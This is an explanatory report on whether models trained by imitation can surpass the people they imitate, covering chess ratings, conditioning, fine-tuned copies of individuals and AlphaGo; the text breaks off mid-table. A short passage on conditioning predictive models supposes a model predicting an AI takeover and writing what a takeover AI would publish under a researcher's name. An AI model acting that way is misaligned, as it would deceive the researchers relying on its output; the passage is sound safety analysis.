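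Low-temperature sampling also makes imitation less safe. A 1000-rated player very rarely plays a whole game to a 1500 standard, but the low-temperature network does so routinely. It can combine moves that many people might play individually into a sequence that none of them could play. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that events unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under their cautious imitator, but that guarantee doesn't apply to this kind of sampling.

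### When specialists write about what they know

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of scattered errors denoising. They distinguish it from selection, in which a model draws on different experts for different questions, and generalisation, in which it combines their knowledge to answer questions that no single expert could. To test all three, they invented about 25,000 people, places and other things, connected by 54,500 facts. Simulated experts wrote paragraphs about this world. Language models trained on those paragraphs had to complete the facts.

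In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and was randomly wrong about the rest. The model got more than 80% of the facts right at a temperature of zero, but was only about as accurate as a single expert at a temperature of 1. For a typical fact, about 20 experts agreed on the right answer while the other 80 gave various wrong ones, much as in the chess example.

Selection doesn't need a low temperature. It gets round the proof about mixtures because specialists don't write equally often about everything. Consider a lawyer and a cryptographer who are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's. On a test with equal numbers of questions from both fields, each scores 60%. If the specialist writes 80% of the text in each field, an imitator of both scores

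$$0.8 \times 90\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 78\%$$

and beats them both. If they write equally often about both fields, it scores 60%. If they mostly write about each other's field, with the shares reversed, it scores 42%.

To test selection, Abreu and colleagues divided the facts into 5,000 topics and gave each expert correct knowledge of only 1% or 10% of the whole. Experts never wrote about topics they knew nothing about in the strictest version of the experiment, and included facts from such topics 20% of the time in the loosest. The model was nearly perfect when there were enough experts who kept closely to their topics, but its accuracy fell as experts wrote more about topics they didn't know. Voting may have contributed to this result, because the experts' wrong beliefs again came from replacing parts of true facts.

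People sometimes write about subjects they don't know well. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes that an imitator will answer questions about water like a hydrologist, but questions about astrology like an astrologer. The imitator does well only on subjects where the people who write the most also know the most.

Without voting, selection can at most match the best author on each question. That would be enough to copy elite researchers, but this kind of selection distinguishes authors by subject rather than ability. Exceptional and ordinary physicists in the same subfield write about the same things, and the ordinary ones together write far more. The exceptional physicists' writing would dominate only on problems that few others write about.

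A model might also infer a writer's ability from the text itself. *What kinds of algorithms do multi-human imitators learn?* suggests that a model could first estimate what kind of person wrote the prompt, then use that person's likely knowledge and attitudes. It might then answer an ordinary researcher's question only as well as an ordinary researcher would, unless the developer adds a signal of ability, such as the player's rating in a chess model.

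### Combining what no one person knows

Generalisation comes closer to discovery. One case in Cunningham's formal model amounts to a puzzle with three unknown numbers. One person knows the second number and the total, and another knows the third number and the total. Neither can work out the first number, but someone who reads both can. Something similar could happen in research if one field has a method that would solve another field's problem.

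Abreu and colleagues tested generalisation with questions that required two facts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film had won. One expert knew who wrote the film, and another knew the award. The model recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and its training included 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both parts. On new questions that combined two experts' knowledge, it answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. Rewording the paragraphs in varied ways raised this to 37%.

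The model got about two-thirds of the new combinations wrong, although in theory it should have been easier to learn the general rule than to memorize the answers. Abreu and colleagues argue that networks prefer simple solutions, and storing 54,500 single facts and a rule for chaining them takes fewer entries than storing 80,000 two-step answers. Given the model's errors, this count must leave out much of what makes chaining hard for a real network.

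Accuracy rose to more than 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate answer, the screenwriter's name. Some expert could then answer the question at each step, so the task again required selection rather than generalisation. A model that reasons in writing might therefore be able to connect distant parts of the scientific literature one step at a time.

However, the test supplied the questions, whereas a researcher has to decide which facts are worth connecting. A set of 54,500 facts contains about 1.5 billion possible pairs, most of which lead to nothing useful, and an imitator would learn how to choose among them from the same crowd. Abreu and colleagues also say that their framework doesn't capture the discovery of new skills, which is part of what distinguishes some elite researchers.

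Imitation might also lead to discovery when the text records nature, as results sections do. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Tycho Brahe, the sixteenth-century astronomer who observed and recorded the positions of the planets but never found the laws behind them. A model that had to predict his next entry for Mars would do better if it worked out those laws. The proof about mixtures allows this, since the model's entries would be no more accurate than Brahe's, even though the model would produce them without looking at the sky.

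Getting such knowledge out of a model could depend on the prompt. Cunningham suggests that a model asked directly where Venus will be on a certain date should give the answer a person of the time would have given. If the prompt is instead the opening of an observation record, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the model could complete it with a prediction based on patterns that no astronomer had noticed. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a model able to predict exactly which errors someone will make need not be equally prone to error itself.

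Several replies to Yudkowsky object that a skill's potential to lower a model's loss is weak evidence that a real network will learn it. The evidence on planets supports them so far. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that language models trained on orbits fail to apply Newton's mechanics, even though doing so would have helped them predict the data.

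## Can a model be told to work like the best people in its data?

A language model trained on many people's work can imitate some of them more than others, depending on the text that comes before its answer. The name of a journal or an author, for example, can make some people's habits more likely to appear. A developer could use such cues to steer the model toward imitating the best people in its data. Chess offers the clearest measurements of how well this works, because its players have ratings.

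### Conditioning as Bayes' rule

If a model has learned its training text perfectly, a signal $s$ changes the probability of each output $y$ as Bayes' rule requires:

$$P(y \mid s) = P(y)\,\frac{P(s \mid y)}{P(s)}$$

The fraction is above one for outputs that appear with the signal more often than average, and below one for the rest. The model only re-weights what it has already learned.

In the earlier example of 999 ordinary researchers and one exceptional one, a perfect imitator of the group solves a problem in about 1.05% of attempts. If every training document starts with its author's name, an operator can raise this to 50%, the exceptional researcher's own rate, by prompting the model with that researcher's name.

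Bayes' rule also limits what a signal can do. For any event $B$,

$$P(B \mid s) \le \frac{P(B)}{P(s)}$$

Conditioning on a signal that appears on one document in 10,000 can make an event at most 10,000 times as likely. Each document that carries the signal becomes exactly 10,000 times as probable, so the distribution moves by $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$ nats, or about 13.3 bits. (A nat is a factor of $e$, and a bit is a factor of two.) A proof that no author in the data could have written still has probability zero.

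The same limit applies to disasters. If the demonstrators would do something catastrophic once in a billion documents, conditioning on a signal found in one in 10,000 documents could make it as common as one in 100,000. The safety case for imitation therefore weakens as the signal gets rarer, unless the people it selects are also unusually careful.

### What a noisy signal selects

Most signals are less informative than the name in that example. Suppose ability and a quality signal both follow the bell curve, with a correlation of $\rho$. People in the top 0.01% on the signal are on average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean on it, but only $\rho \times 3.96$ standard deviations above the mean in ability. The table shows what a developer gets by asking for that top 0.01%. For comparison, 0.1% of all researchers are at the elite level.

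| Correlation of signal with ability | Average ability, in standard deviations | Where that average falls | Share at elite level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | top 12% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | top 2.4% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 2.8 | top 0.3% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | top 0.02% | 84% |

If a signal has a correlation of 0.5 with ability, asking for someone who ranks one in 10,000 on the signal typically gets someone who ranks about one in 42 in ability. The request applies 9.2 nats of selection (the natural log of 10,000), but only about 2 of them select for ability. The rest select for whatever else the signal measures, such as fame or a fashionable subject. Still, one in ten of the people selected would be at the elite level, a hundred times the usual rate.

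A developer should label each paper with its author's whole citation record rather than with the paper's own citations. In Sinatra and colleagues' model, the log impact of a single paper has a correlation of only 0.43 with its author's $Q$, while the average log impact of 30 papers by the same author has a correlation of about 0.93. The model also implies that the most-cited paper in 10,000 typically comes from someone with about twice the median $Q$, working on a project with about 31 times the median luck. However, $Q$ itself may partly reflect reputation.

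### Asking for success

Developers could also label each piece of work with how well it turned out and then ask the model for a high score. The model still learns only to predict what people did, but the record now includes the results. Researchers call this return-conditioned supervised learning, where the return is the total score of one attempt. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data it produces

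$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

$\beta(a \mid s)$ is how often the demonstrators took action $a$ in situation $s$, and $g$ is the score the operator asks for. The formula is Bayes' rule again, with the score as the signal. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it with several scores at once, so an operator can ask for a particular value of each.

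Asking a model for a high score can lead it to copy lucky choices rather than skilled ones. In one of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, demonstrators choose a safe action half the time and a gamble the other half. Suppose the safe action always scores 0.99, while the gamble scores 1 once in 100 attempts and otherwise 0. A model asked for a score of 1 will always gamble, because only the gamble has ever scored 1, and it will average 0.01.

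Asking for a slightly lower score would solve that problem, but it doesn't always help. In another example, 1% of demonstrators use a method that works 99% of the time, and everyone else uses one that works 1% of the time. Each group then produces half of all successes, so a model asked for success uses the good method only half the time.

The exceptional researcher is rarer still, at one in 1,000, so ordinary researchers produce about 95% of the successes. If they succeed because an experiment happens to work, copying their methods doesn't reproduce their luck. A model conditioned on success would then solve about 3.3% of new problems, three times the unconditioned rate but far below the exceptional researcher's 50%. Conditioning on two successes in a row would do much better, because the exceptional researcher accounts for about 71% of such records.

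Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a general limit on the shortfall. If an attempt has $H$ steps, each scoring between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{score requested} - \text{average score achieved} \le \epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha} + 2\right)H^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest chance that a step turns out differently from usual, and $\alpha$ is how often the requested score appears in the data. If chance plays no part, $\epsilon$ is zero and the model gets the score it asks for. Conditioning on success should therefore be more reliable in mathematics, where a correct proof is correct every time, than in laboratory work.

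Rare scores also require much more data. The team's limit on the error from a finite dataset grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$, so it is 100 times looser for a 1-in-10,000 score than for a 1-in-100 score. In the worst case they construct, a task with 20 steps would need around ten billion attempts. A model can need fewer attempts if what it learns from low-scoring ones also applies to high-scoring ones.

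Return conditioning can't in general join the good first half of one attempt to the good second half of another, even with unlimited data. This matters if great research requires skill at all eight of Shockley's hurdles. In the earlier example, only one paper in 100 million was excellent at all eight, so a single label for each whole paper would be almost useless. Separate labels for the choice of problem, the design and the write-up might work better, since one paper in ten was excellent at any given hurdle, but somebody would have to judge each part of each paper.

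### What a rating setting achieves in chess

Maia-3, a recent successor to the chess program that inspired *Transcendence*, predicts the move a person would play from the board and both players' ratings. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, trained it on fast games from Lichess, sampling them so that weak and strong players appeared about equally often. The network learns one vector for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and blends them to represent any rating $k$ in between:

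$$e_k = \gamma\,e_{\text{weak}} + (1-\gamma)\,e_{\text{strong}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{5000-k}{5000}$$

A rating of 2500 is thus an even blend. An operator can change the rating without changing the network's weights. The project's website, Maia Chess, offers ratings from 600 to 2600, although the formula accepts numbers far beyond any human player's.

The largest version of Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human chess moves correctly, but its accuracy falls for games rated above 2600. Making the network larger improved its predictions several times as much for strong players as for weak ones. Monroe and colleagues suggest that strong play is more consistent but harder to work out, whereas much of the error on weak players comes from randomness that no model could predict.

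A model can predict most of a strong player's moves and still play worse than that player, because one blunder can lose a game. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) measured playing strength directly in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They built Allie, which represents ratings in much the same way, and collected 7,483 games that people played against several versions of Allie and an earlier Maia. The table gives the rating at which each of three versions of Allie played.

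| Version of Allie | Against players rated about 1100 | Against players rated about 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Set to the opponent's rating | 1134 | 2136 |
| Set to 2500, always playing its most probable move | 1799 | 2260 |
| Set to the opponent's rating, with search | 1196 | 2528 |

Allie's rating setting worked well against weak players but fell about 360 points short against the strongest. Choosing the most probable move closed only about a third of that gap. These figures are rough because the version fixed at 2500 performed at very different levels against different opponents. Even so, the setting clearly didn't make Allie a 2500-rated player.

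Allie closed the gap with search. Before each move, it looked ahead through about 50 continuations on average, and through more when it predicted that a person would think for longer. It judged the resulting positions with an evaluation learned from the results of human games. Allie had therefore learned enough from people to play at 2500, but only with search.

A model trained on unfiltered Lichess data and asked to play like a 3000-rated player would mostly imitate computers. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) reports that accounts registered as bots or flagged for breaking the site's rules made 76–98% of the moves in that data at ratings of 3000 or more, but almost none at club level.

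Carlson removed those accounts and trained a small network to correct Maia-3's predictions for strong players. For players rated at least 3000, training on more elite games lowered the cross-entropy by only about 0.5%. An otherwise identical network that also received Stockfish's evaluation of each candidate move lowered it by a further 9.6%. The human's move was among Maia-3's 16 most probable moves 99.7% of the time. Carlson interprets these results to mean that Maia-3 lacked the calculation needed to determine which candidate moves would work.

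The correcting network had only 1.7 million parameters and left Maia-3 unchanged, so a large model trained from scratch on elite games might do better. If the result holds more widely, a developer can't get elite work just by improving the label, because the model would also need time to work through the options.

### Skill that nobody labelled

A model can also infer a player's ability without being given a rating. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained a network with 50 million parameters to predict the text of 16 million Lichess games, one character at a time. He then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on an untrained network.

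This estimate of skill affected how the network played. Karvonen took the network's average activity during 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted its average during 2,000 games by weak ones, and used the difference as a "skill vector" that he could add to the network's activity or subtract from it. The table shows how often the network beat Stockfish's weakest setting.

| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
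|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

Karvonen suggests that the random moves looked like a game between beginners, so the network predicted beginners' moves. Adding skill then restored ability that the random moves had suppressed. In a normal game there was little to restore, because the average player in the data was already stronger than the network.

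*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) looked for this kind of hidden ability in Maia-2, an earlier model that takes a player's rating as input. The study used positions in which Maia-2 blunders at low ratings and finds the best move at high ones. Probes detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, with about 96% accuracy at every rating. So at low ratings, Maia-2 still represented threats that its moves failed to address.

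Next, the team retrained only the network's final layer, separately for each of 71 concepts. At ratings below 1200, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. The final layer can only re-weight what the rest of the network has computed, so the network already contained the information needed for a better move. But a layer retrained on one concept usually made play worse in positions that depended on a different one.

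This doesn't imply that a model at its highest setting also has unused ability. The correct answers in this experiment were moves that Maia-2 already found at high ratings, and accuracy in the highest band rose only from 89.4% to 91.2%. Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way.

A higher rating changes more than the last step of the computation. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, switched off Maia-3's attention heads, which carry information between squares, one at a time. The heads that mattered for knight forks (moves that attack two pieces at once) were on average 0.88 layers deeper in the eight-layer network at a rating of 2500 than at 700. The shift was smaller for quiet moves and blunders. A higher rating can therefore make the network use more of its later processing, but only processing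 it already learned in training.

### Labels, names and personas for researchers

Research has no equivalent of a chess rating, so a developer would have to use a substitute. Allen-Zhu and Li's special token helped a model store the biographies that followed it, but that token always correctly distinguished useful text from junk. A quality label for research would have to distinguish excellent papers from competent ones, probably using citations or reviewers' scores, which are much noisier.

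The name of a journal or website is easy to collect, but it covers many writers with different levels of ability. Suppose 1% of a leading journal's authors were at the elite level, ten times the usual rate. A model asked to write like that journal would still imitate someone below that level 99 times in 100.

Giving a model an author's name points it to the right person, but also to that person's favourite subjects and phrases, and to whatever their co-authors wrote. In chess, names add little. Carlson also gave the correcting network a learned vector for each player, which lowered the cross-entropy by 0.41% across all players rated above 2500 and by 1.1% for those rated 3000 or more. For the 3000+ group, the network with Stockfish's evaluations had already lowered it by 21.9%. Names may matter more in research, since researchers have far more freedom than players choosing among a few dozen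 legal moves.

The easiest signal to try is a persona in the prompt, such as Jiao and colleagues' example "Act as if you were a world-class programmer". This helps a base model only if similar words precede good work in its training text. Great programmers seldom introduce their code that way, but advertisements and fiction often use such language. The opening of a careful technical paper might work better because it resembles what strong researchers write.

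Commercial chatbots may respond differently, since they are later trained to follow instructions. But Jiao and colleagues' review of research on simulated students suggests that prompting a model for a level of proficiency is unreliable. Some models match the requested level better than others, and a model simulating a novice may still reason like an expert. They add that prompting for a level doesn't show that the model has adopted it.

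### Prompting for research that nobody has done

Some AI safety researchers want to use conditioning to get work that doesn't exist yet. John Wentworth describes the usual version as asking a model for one of his own posts from the year 2050. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) develops a related idea, treating a language model as a predictor of the world and the prompt as evidence about where a text comes from. An operator would describe a situation in which capable people had worked on the problem, and the model would predict what they wrote.

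Wentworth calls this the best of the "dumb" ideas for making AI safe, but sees a serious problem. A useful post from 2050 would have to contain things nobody has worked out yet, so the model must predict well beyond its data. A model that is too good at this might predict that AI will have taken over by 2050, and write what such an AI would publish under his name. Hubinger and his co-authors share this worry, and look for prompts that make the model more likely to predict human-written text.

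Computers make most of the moves played under the highest ratings on Lichess, so a model told to play at that level may imitate a computer instead of a top human player. This is a harmless version of a problem that is also developing in text. Language models wrote nearly half of the K2 Team's corpus, so even a model prompted for an excellent paper from next year might predict another model's writing.

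Wentworth generalizes from this that imitating people "buys a limited number of bits". If humanity has a 1-in-32 chance of surviving advanced AI, it needs five bits of improvement, because $2^5 = 32$. If the chance is one in a million, it needs about 20. An operator could then prompt for a future in which AI doesn't take over, but such futures would be so rare that most of them would be strange. An asteroid or a nuclear war might have prevented the takeover, and neither would leave researchers working in peace. Wentworth notes that a prompt only selects among futures to which the model already assigns some probability. To put researchers in a stable world of the operator's choosing, someone would have to change the model's internal representation of the world.

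One commenter replied that a very unlikely prompt can still be easy for a model to continue, and gave the example of a list of which days were rainy and which were sunny. If each day's weather were as unpredictable as a coin toss, any particular two-week sequence would have a 1-in-16,384 chance of occurring, making it rarer than the 1-in-10,000 signal. The commenter imagined choosing the weather on election days so that politicians who favour strict AI regulation would win, which would make a hostile AI less likely. But the commenter conceded that the model might attribute such convenient weather to an AI controlling it.

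By Bayes' rule, a signal that carries $b$ bits can make an event up to $2^b$ times as likely, but only if the two tend to occur together. The weather list carries 14 bits and makes a mathematical proof no more likely. The exceptional researcher's name carries 10 bits, because it appears on one document in 1,000. It makes success about 48 times as likely, a gain of 5.6 bits. The commenter is therefore right that rarity alone doesn't make a prompt hard to use.

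Wentworth's principle holds up better for rare achievements. An operator can type "a correct proof follows", but the model still has to find the proof. It must favour first steps that lead to correct proofs, and that takes much of the skill needed to prove the theorem. A model without that skill would write something that looks like a correct proof. If one attempt in 10,000 would have worked anyway, the operator would need about 10,000 attempts and a verifier to find it. The number of bits a prompt can contribute depends on what the model has learned about the difference between good work and work that only looks good.

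Another commenter proposed avoiding distant dates by having the model repeatedly predict a researcher waking up on the same day. The researcher would have written notes from every previous round but no memory of those rounds. Each prediction would stay close to the training data, and the real researcher could occasionally check that the predictions were still on track. Any progress beyond what one person can do in a day would have to be carried from round to round in the notes.

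## Can a model be fine-tuned into a copy of one outstanding person?

A prompt or a rating can only select from what a model has already learned. Fine-tuning changes the model by continuing its training on a smaller set of data, such as one person's games or books. This is still imitation learning, because the model only learns to predict what the person did.

Developers start from a population model, trained on data from many people, because one person's record is too small to train a model in a game or a language from scratch. The quality of the copy may therefore depend as much on the population model as on the person.

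### How it works and how much data it needs

The most thorough method adjusts every weight in the network. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) used it on Maia, the program trained on amateurs' moves, to make a separate version for each of 400 amateurs who had each played at least 20,000 games on Lichess. Starting from random weights instead of Maia's made the predictions much worse.

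This method needs thousands of games. For players with 5,000 games, the personal version predicted 55.0% of moves, compared with 53.2% for the standard Maia closest to their rating. For players with 1,000 games, it did worse than the standard Maia (49.7% against 52.7%), probably because it fitted the details of those games too closely.

A cheaper method leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them, called an adapter. If a layer's weights form a table $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted layer uses

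$$W = W_0 + AB^{T}$$

where $A$ and $B$ have $d$ rows but only $r$ columns each. With $d = 1{,}000$ and $r = 16$, training adjusts 32,000 numbers instead of a million.

In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) represented each of 47,864 Lichess players with a "style vector" of just 256 numbers. The players share one set of adapters, and each player's vector determines how much the network uses each adapter. Once the adapters are trained, 100 games are enough to fit a vector for a new player. The predictions were within about 1% of those from separately trained models and took roughly 1% of the computation. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette, 2026) reports that another system, Maia4All, needs as few as 20 games from a new player, but it first learns from other players with about 2,500 games each.

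These methods need little data from each person because they also learn from other people's games. A style vector can only mix adapters that the whole group shares, so it is probably worst at capturing what only one person does. If that person is outstanding, this may be what a developer wants to copy.

A model fine-tuned on an elite researcher's papers would also learn much more about how the researcher writes than about how they decide what to work on. Under the earlier assumptions, the researcher's 200 papers contain about 900,000 words but only about 200 choices of problem. By comparison, 5,000 chess games contain roughly 200,000 moves by the player.

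### Copies of chess players

Two more recent projects tried to copy much stronger players. Sogliuzzo and colleagues trained one vector for each of 16 famous players of the twentieth century, such as Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov, and left the rest of Maia-2 unchanged. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) copied ten of today's best grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, using between about 1,200 and 11,000 games for each player. They fine-tuned all the weights of Karvonen's small network, which reads games as text.

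| Players copied | What training adjusts for each player | Gain in moves matched (percentage points) | Style | Playing strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 amateurs | Every weight | 4 to 5 | Recognisable | Not tested |
| 47,864 amateurs | 256 numbers | 4.6 | Recognisable | Tested only against other copies |
| 16 famous players | One vector | 0.5 | Slightly closer | Not tested |
| 10 grandmasters | Every weight | 2.0 | Recognisable | Far below the originals |

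The copies of amateurs closely match how each player plays. Given 100 games by one of the 400 players, McIlroy-Young and colleagues could identify the player 98% of the time by checking which copy best predicted the moves. This worked at least as well when they used only blunders, so the copies had learned each player's characteristic mistakes, like the robot in Christiano's example that fails in almost exactly the way a human does. A faithful copy of a great scientist would presumably also have the scientist's blind spots.

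Exceptional chess players are harder to copy. McIlroy-Young and colleagues got smaller gains when they first tried fine-tuning on grandmasters, and suggest that the strongest players mostly choose near-optimal moves, which ordinary chess engines already predict well. Top players are also harder to tell apart. Frisoni and colleagues describe an earlier identification method that recognised 85% of amateurs without seeing their opening moves, but only 31% of highly ranked players. A version trained on other games by the same highly ranked players recognised only 27% of them.

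The grandmaster copies mostly learned what was specific to each player. On average, a copy predicted 48.3% of its own grandmaster's moves, compared with 46.3% before fine-tuning. Copies of the other grandmasters predicted 46.6% of the same moves, barely more than the network did before fine-tuning.

The copies also played far worse than the people they imitated. Against Stockfish's weakest setting, rated about 1,320, they scored between 58% and 66% of the points, which corresponds to a rating of roughly 1,400 under the usual formula. The grandmasters' average rating is 2,817, and a player that strong would expect to win practically every game against this setting. Some of the copies' losses came from illegal moves, which forfeited the game. Ruling those out raised the five best copies to an average of 77%, or a rating of about 1,530.

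These ratings are rough, and the original network was weak, scoring 54% against the same opponent. A stronger network would probably have produced stronger copies. But fine-tuning on a few thousand of a grandmaster's games didn't give the network the ability it lacked.

Frisoni and colleagues then joined the five best copies into a single network that mainly uses two of them at each step. This mixture scored 69.7%, more than any single copy. It also beat mixtures of the same size whose parts had been trained on randomly shuffled games by the same grandmasters, so keeping each person's games together seems to help. With illegal moves ruled out, however, the mixture scored 78.1%, slightly less than the copy of Anish Giri (79.0%), so much of its advantage may have come from making fewer illegal moves.

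Style vectors allow a different kind of combination. Omi and colleagues blended the vector of a weaker player, $u_w$, with that of a stronger one, $u_s$:

$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_w + \lambda\,u_s$$

As $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1, the blend won more of its games against the copy of the stronger player, reaching about half at $\lambda = 1$. This shows that playing strength can vary smoothly between two people. It doesn't show that the copies are as strong as the people, because at $\lambda = 1$ the stronger copy is playing itself. Values above 1 would test whether moving further in the same direction raises playing strength beyond the stronger player's, but the experiment stopped at 1.

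Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that counting matched moves is a poor test of style, since people vary their play. They instead compared the overall pattern of changes on the board, using a measure on which 0 means identical. Two samples of one player's games differed by 0.046 on average, and no two players differed by less than 0.101. Fine-tuning reduced the average difference between the copies and the originals from 0.159 to 0.141. Adding a short search reduced it to 0.101, although the copies then matched only 26.3% of moves. So even the best copies were, on average, about as far from the originals as the two most similar players were from each other. They warn that search may improve this score partly by smoothing out the pattern rather than capturing style.

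### A philosopher and thirty authors

Language models have come closer to passing for the person they copy. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. They asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model, without picking the best ones. Then they asked 425 people to find Dennett's answer among the five.

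*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that the 25 experts on Dennett's work were right 51% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants did little better than chance.

The experts chose Dennett's answer 51% of the time, about four times as often as the average machine answer (12%). But on two of the ten questions, they chose one of the machine's answers more often than his. GPT-3 is also a very old model, and a newer one would probably be harder to distinguish from Dennett.

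In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) fine-tuned a separate GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living literary authors. They cut the books into passages of 250 to 650 words and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each one. They then trained each model to turn the descriptions back into the author's original passages.

The models competed against 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes. The writers and the models each received a detailed description of a passage that the models had not trained on, and wrote up to 450 words in the author's style. The 28 writers and 516 other readers with college degrees then compared the results without knowing which were which. No writer judged their own work.

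The table shows how often readers preferred the AI's version. The figures for prompting alone are calculated from the published odds ratios. They cover 50 authors and three companies' models, which received only instructions and 20 sample passages.

| Readers and question | Prompting alone | Fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
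| Other readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Other readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning worked much better than prompting and didn't need an unusually large amount of text. Judging from the published costs, it took roughly 1 to 11 million training tokens per author, with no clear benefit from more. An elite researcher's papers contain an estimated 1.2 million tokens, which would be near the bottom of that range.

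Part of the gain may have come from removing a chatbot's habits rather than learning the author's skill. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from prompts alone but only 3% of those from the fine-tuned models, which used fewer clichés. GPT-4o had also gone through reward optimisation, so the result isn't clean evidence about imitation.

The models beat trained writers who were imitating an author. This doesn't show that the models matched the author, because nobody compared the quality of their passages with the author's own, which readers saw only as a reference for judging style. The models also received a description of what should happen in the scene. The equivalent in research would be to give a model a detailed summary of a paper's argument and results, then ask it to write the paper in a particular scientist's style.

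### Digital twins

A digital twin is a model built to answer questions as a particular person would. One way to make one is to give a language model the person's answers to a survey. Researchers can then test it on questions whose answers were held back. Often the survey answers go into the prompt, without fine-tuning.

The share of answers a twin gets right can be misleading unless it is compared with the share that guessing the most common answer in the population would get right. Suppose someone who retakes a survey gives the same answer 80% of the time, their twin matches 68% of their original answers, and guessing would match 60%. The twin is 85% as accurate as the person, but it gains only 8 of the 20 percentage points between guessing and the person's own consistency, or 40%. The chess studies similarly compare a personal model with a population model.

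Even a perfect match on a survey would show only that the twin had learned someone's opinions. A survey could still help study research taste. A scientist might say which of several hundred proposals they would pursue, and a twin could then predict their choices among new ones. Someone would have to carry out the projects to find out whether those choices were good.

### Testing a copy on original work

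A model could pass for Dennett by restating arguments he had already published. To test whether a copy can produce a researcher's next original work, a developer could take a base model whose training data ended before a chosen date and fine-tune it on everything the researcher had written by that date. The copy would get the literature and tools available at the time, but it would have to choose its own problems. Experts would then judge its papers alongside the researcher's later ones without knowing who wrote them.

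The judges should score how good the work is, not how much it resembles the researcher's. A copy might have an excellent idea that the researcher never had, or imitate the style of the researcher's later papers without reaching their results. The copy should also be compared with the same base model before fine-tuning and with a version fine-tuned on the work of an average researcher in the field. If all three did equally well, copying this particular person would have added nothing.

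Leaks would be hard to prevent, because the base model must not have trained on the later papers, drafts of them, talks about them, or other people's work that builds on them.

Luck also makes it hard to compare the copy's papers with the researcher's. Suppose the judges' scores vary as much from paper to paper as citations do in Sinatra and colleagues' model. If the researcher's $Q$ is three standard deviations above the median and the copy's is at the median, it takes about nine papers from each for the expected gap to be three times its standard error. If the copy is only one standard deviation below the researcher, reaching the same ratio takes about 80 papers from each. Few people write that many after any date a developer might choose.

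*IdeaTaste* compared AI proposals with what researchers went on to do, but its agents were not copies of individual researchers. The closest test of individual copies comes from chess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues tested copies of 400 players on every game those players played in December 2020, after all the games used for training. The copies predicted moves in these games about as well as in unseen games from earlier years. By the thirtieth move, counting both players' moves, only 0.02% of positions in unseen games had appeared in the training data, so memorized positions can't explain the copies' accuracy.

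This is good evidence that a copy can reproduce a person's habits in new situations. But chess players face the same kind of problem in every game, and most change little in a month, whereas a researcher's next important paper may depend on something they learned after the training data was collected. The test also measured only whether the copies would choose the same moves as the players, so it doesn't show whether they would win as many games.

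## How strong have players trained only by imitation become?

Games test imitation learning more cleanly than research does, because players have ratings, servers keep complete records of millions of games, and a program can play as many games as its developers like against opponents of known strength. The best-documented attempts to imitate strong players date from 2016 to 2023 and involved the board game Go and the computer game StarCraft II. In both games, developers measured the strength of a network trained only by imitation and then added reward optimisation or search, so we can compare the stages.

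### Go

AlphaGo, by Google DeepMind, was the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go without a handicap. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo's developers first trained a network to predict human moves. The network learned from 28.4 million positions taken from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server. The players were ranked 6 to 9 dan, near the top of the server's scale.

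The most accurate version predicted 57.0% of moves in positions it hadn't seen, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system. Small differences in accuracy had large effects on playing strength. A network that predicted 55.9% of moves won 67% of its games against one that predicted 55.4%.

The table shows how strong AlphaGo was with and without its other parts.

| Player | Rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone | 1517 |
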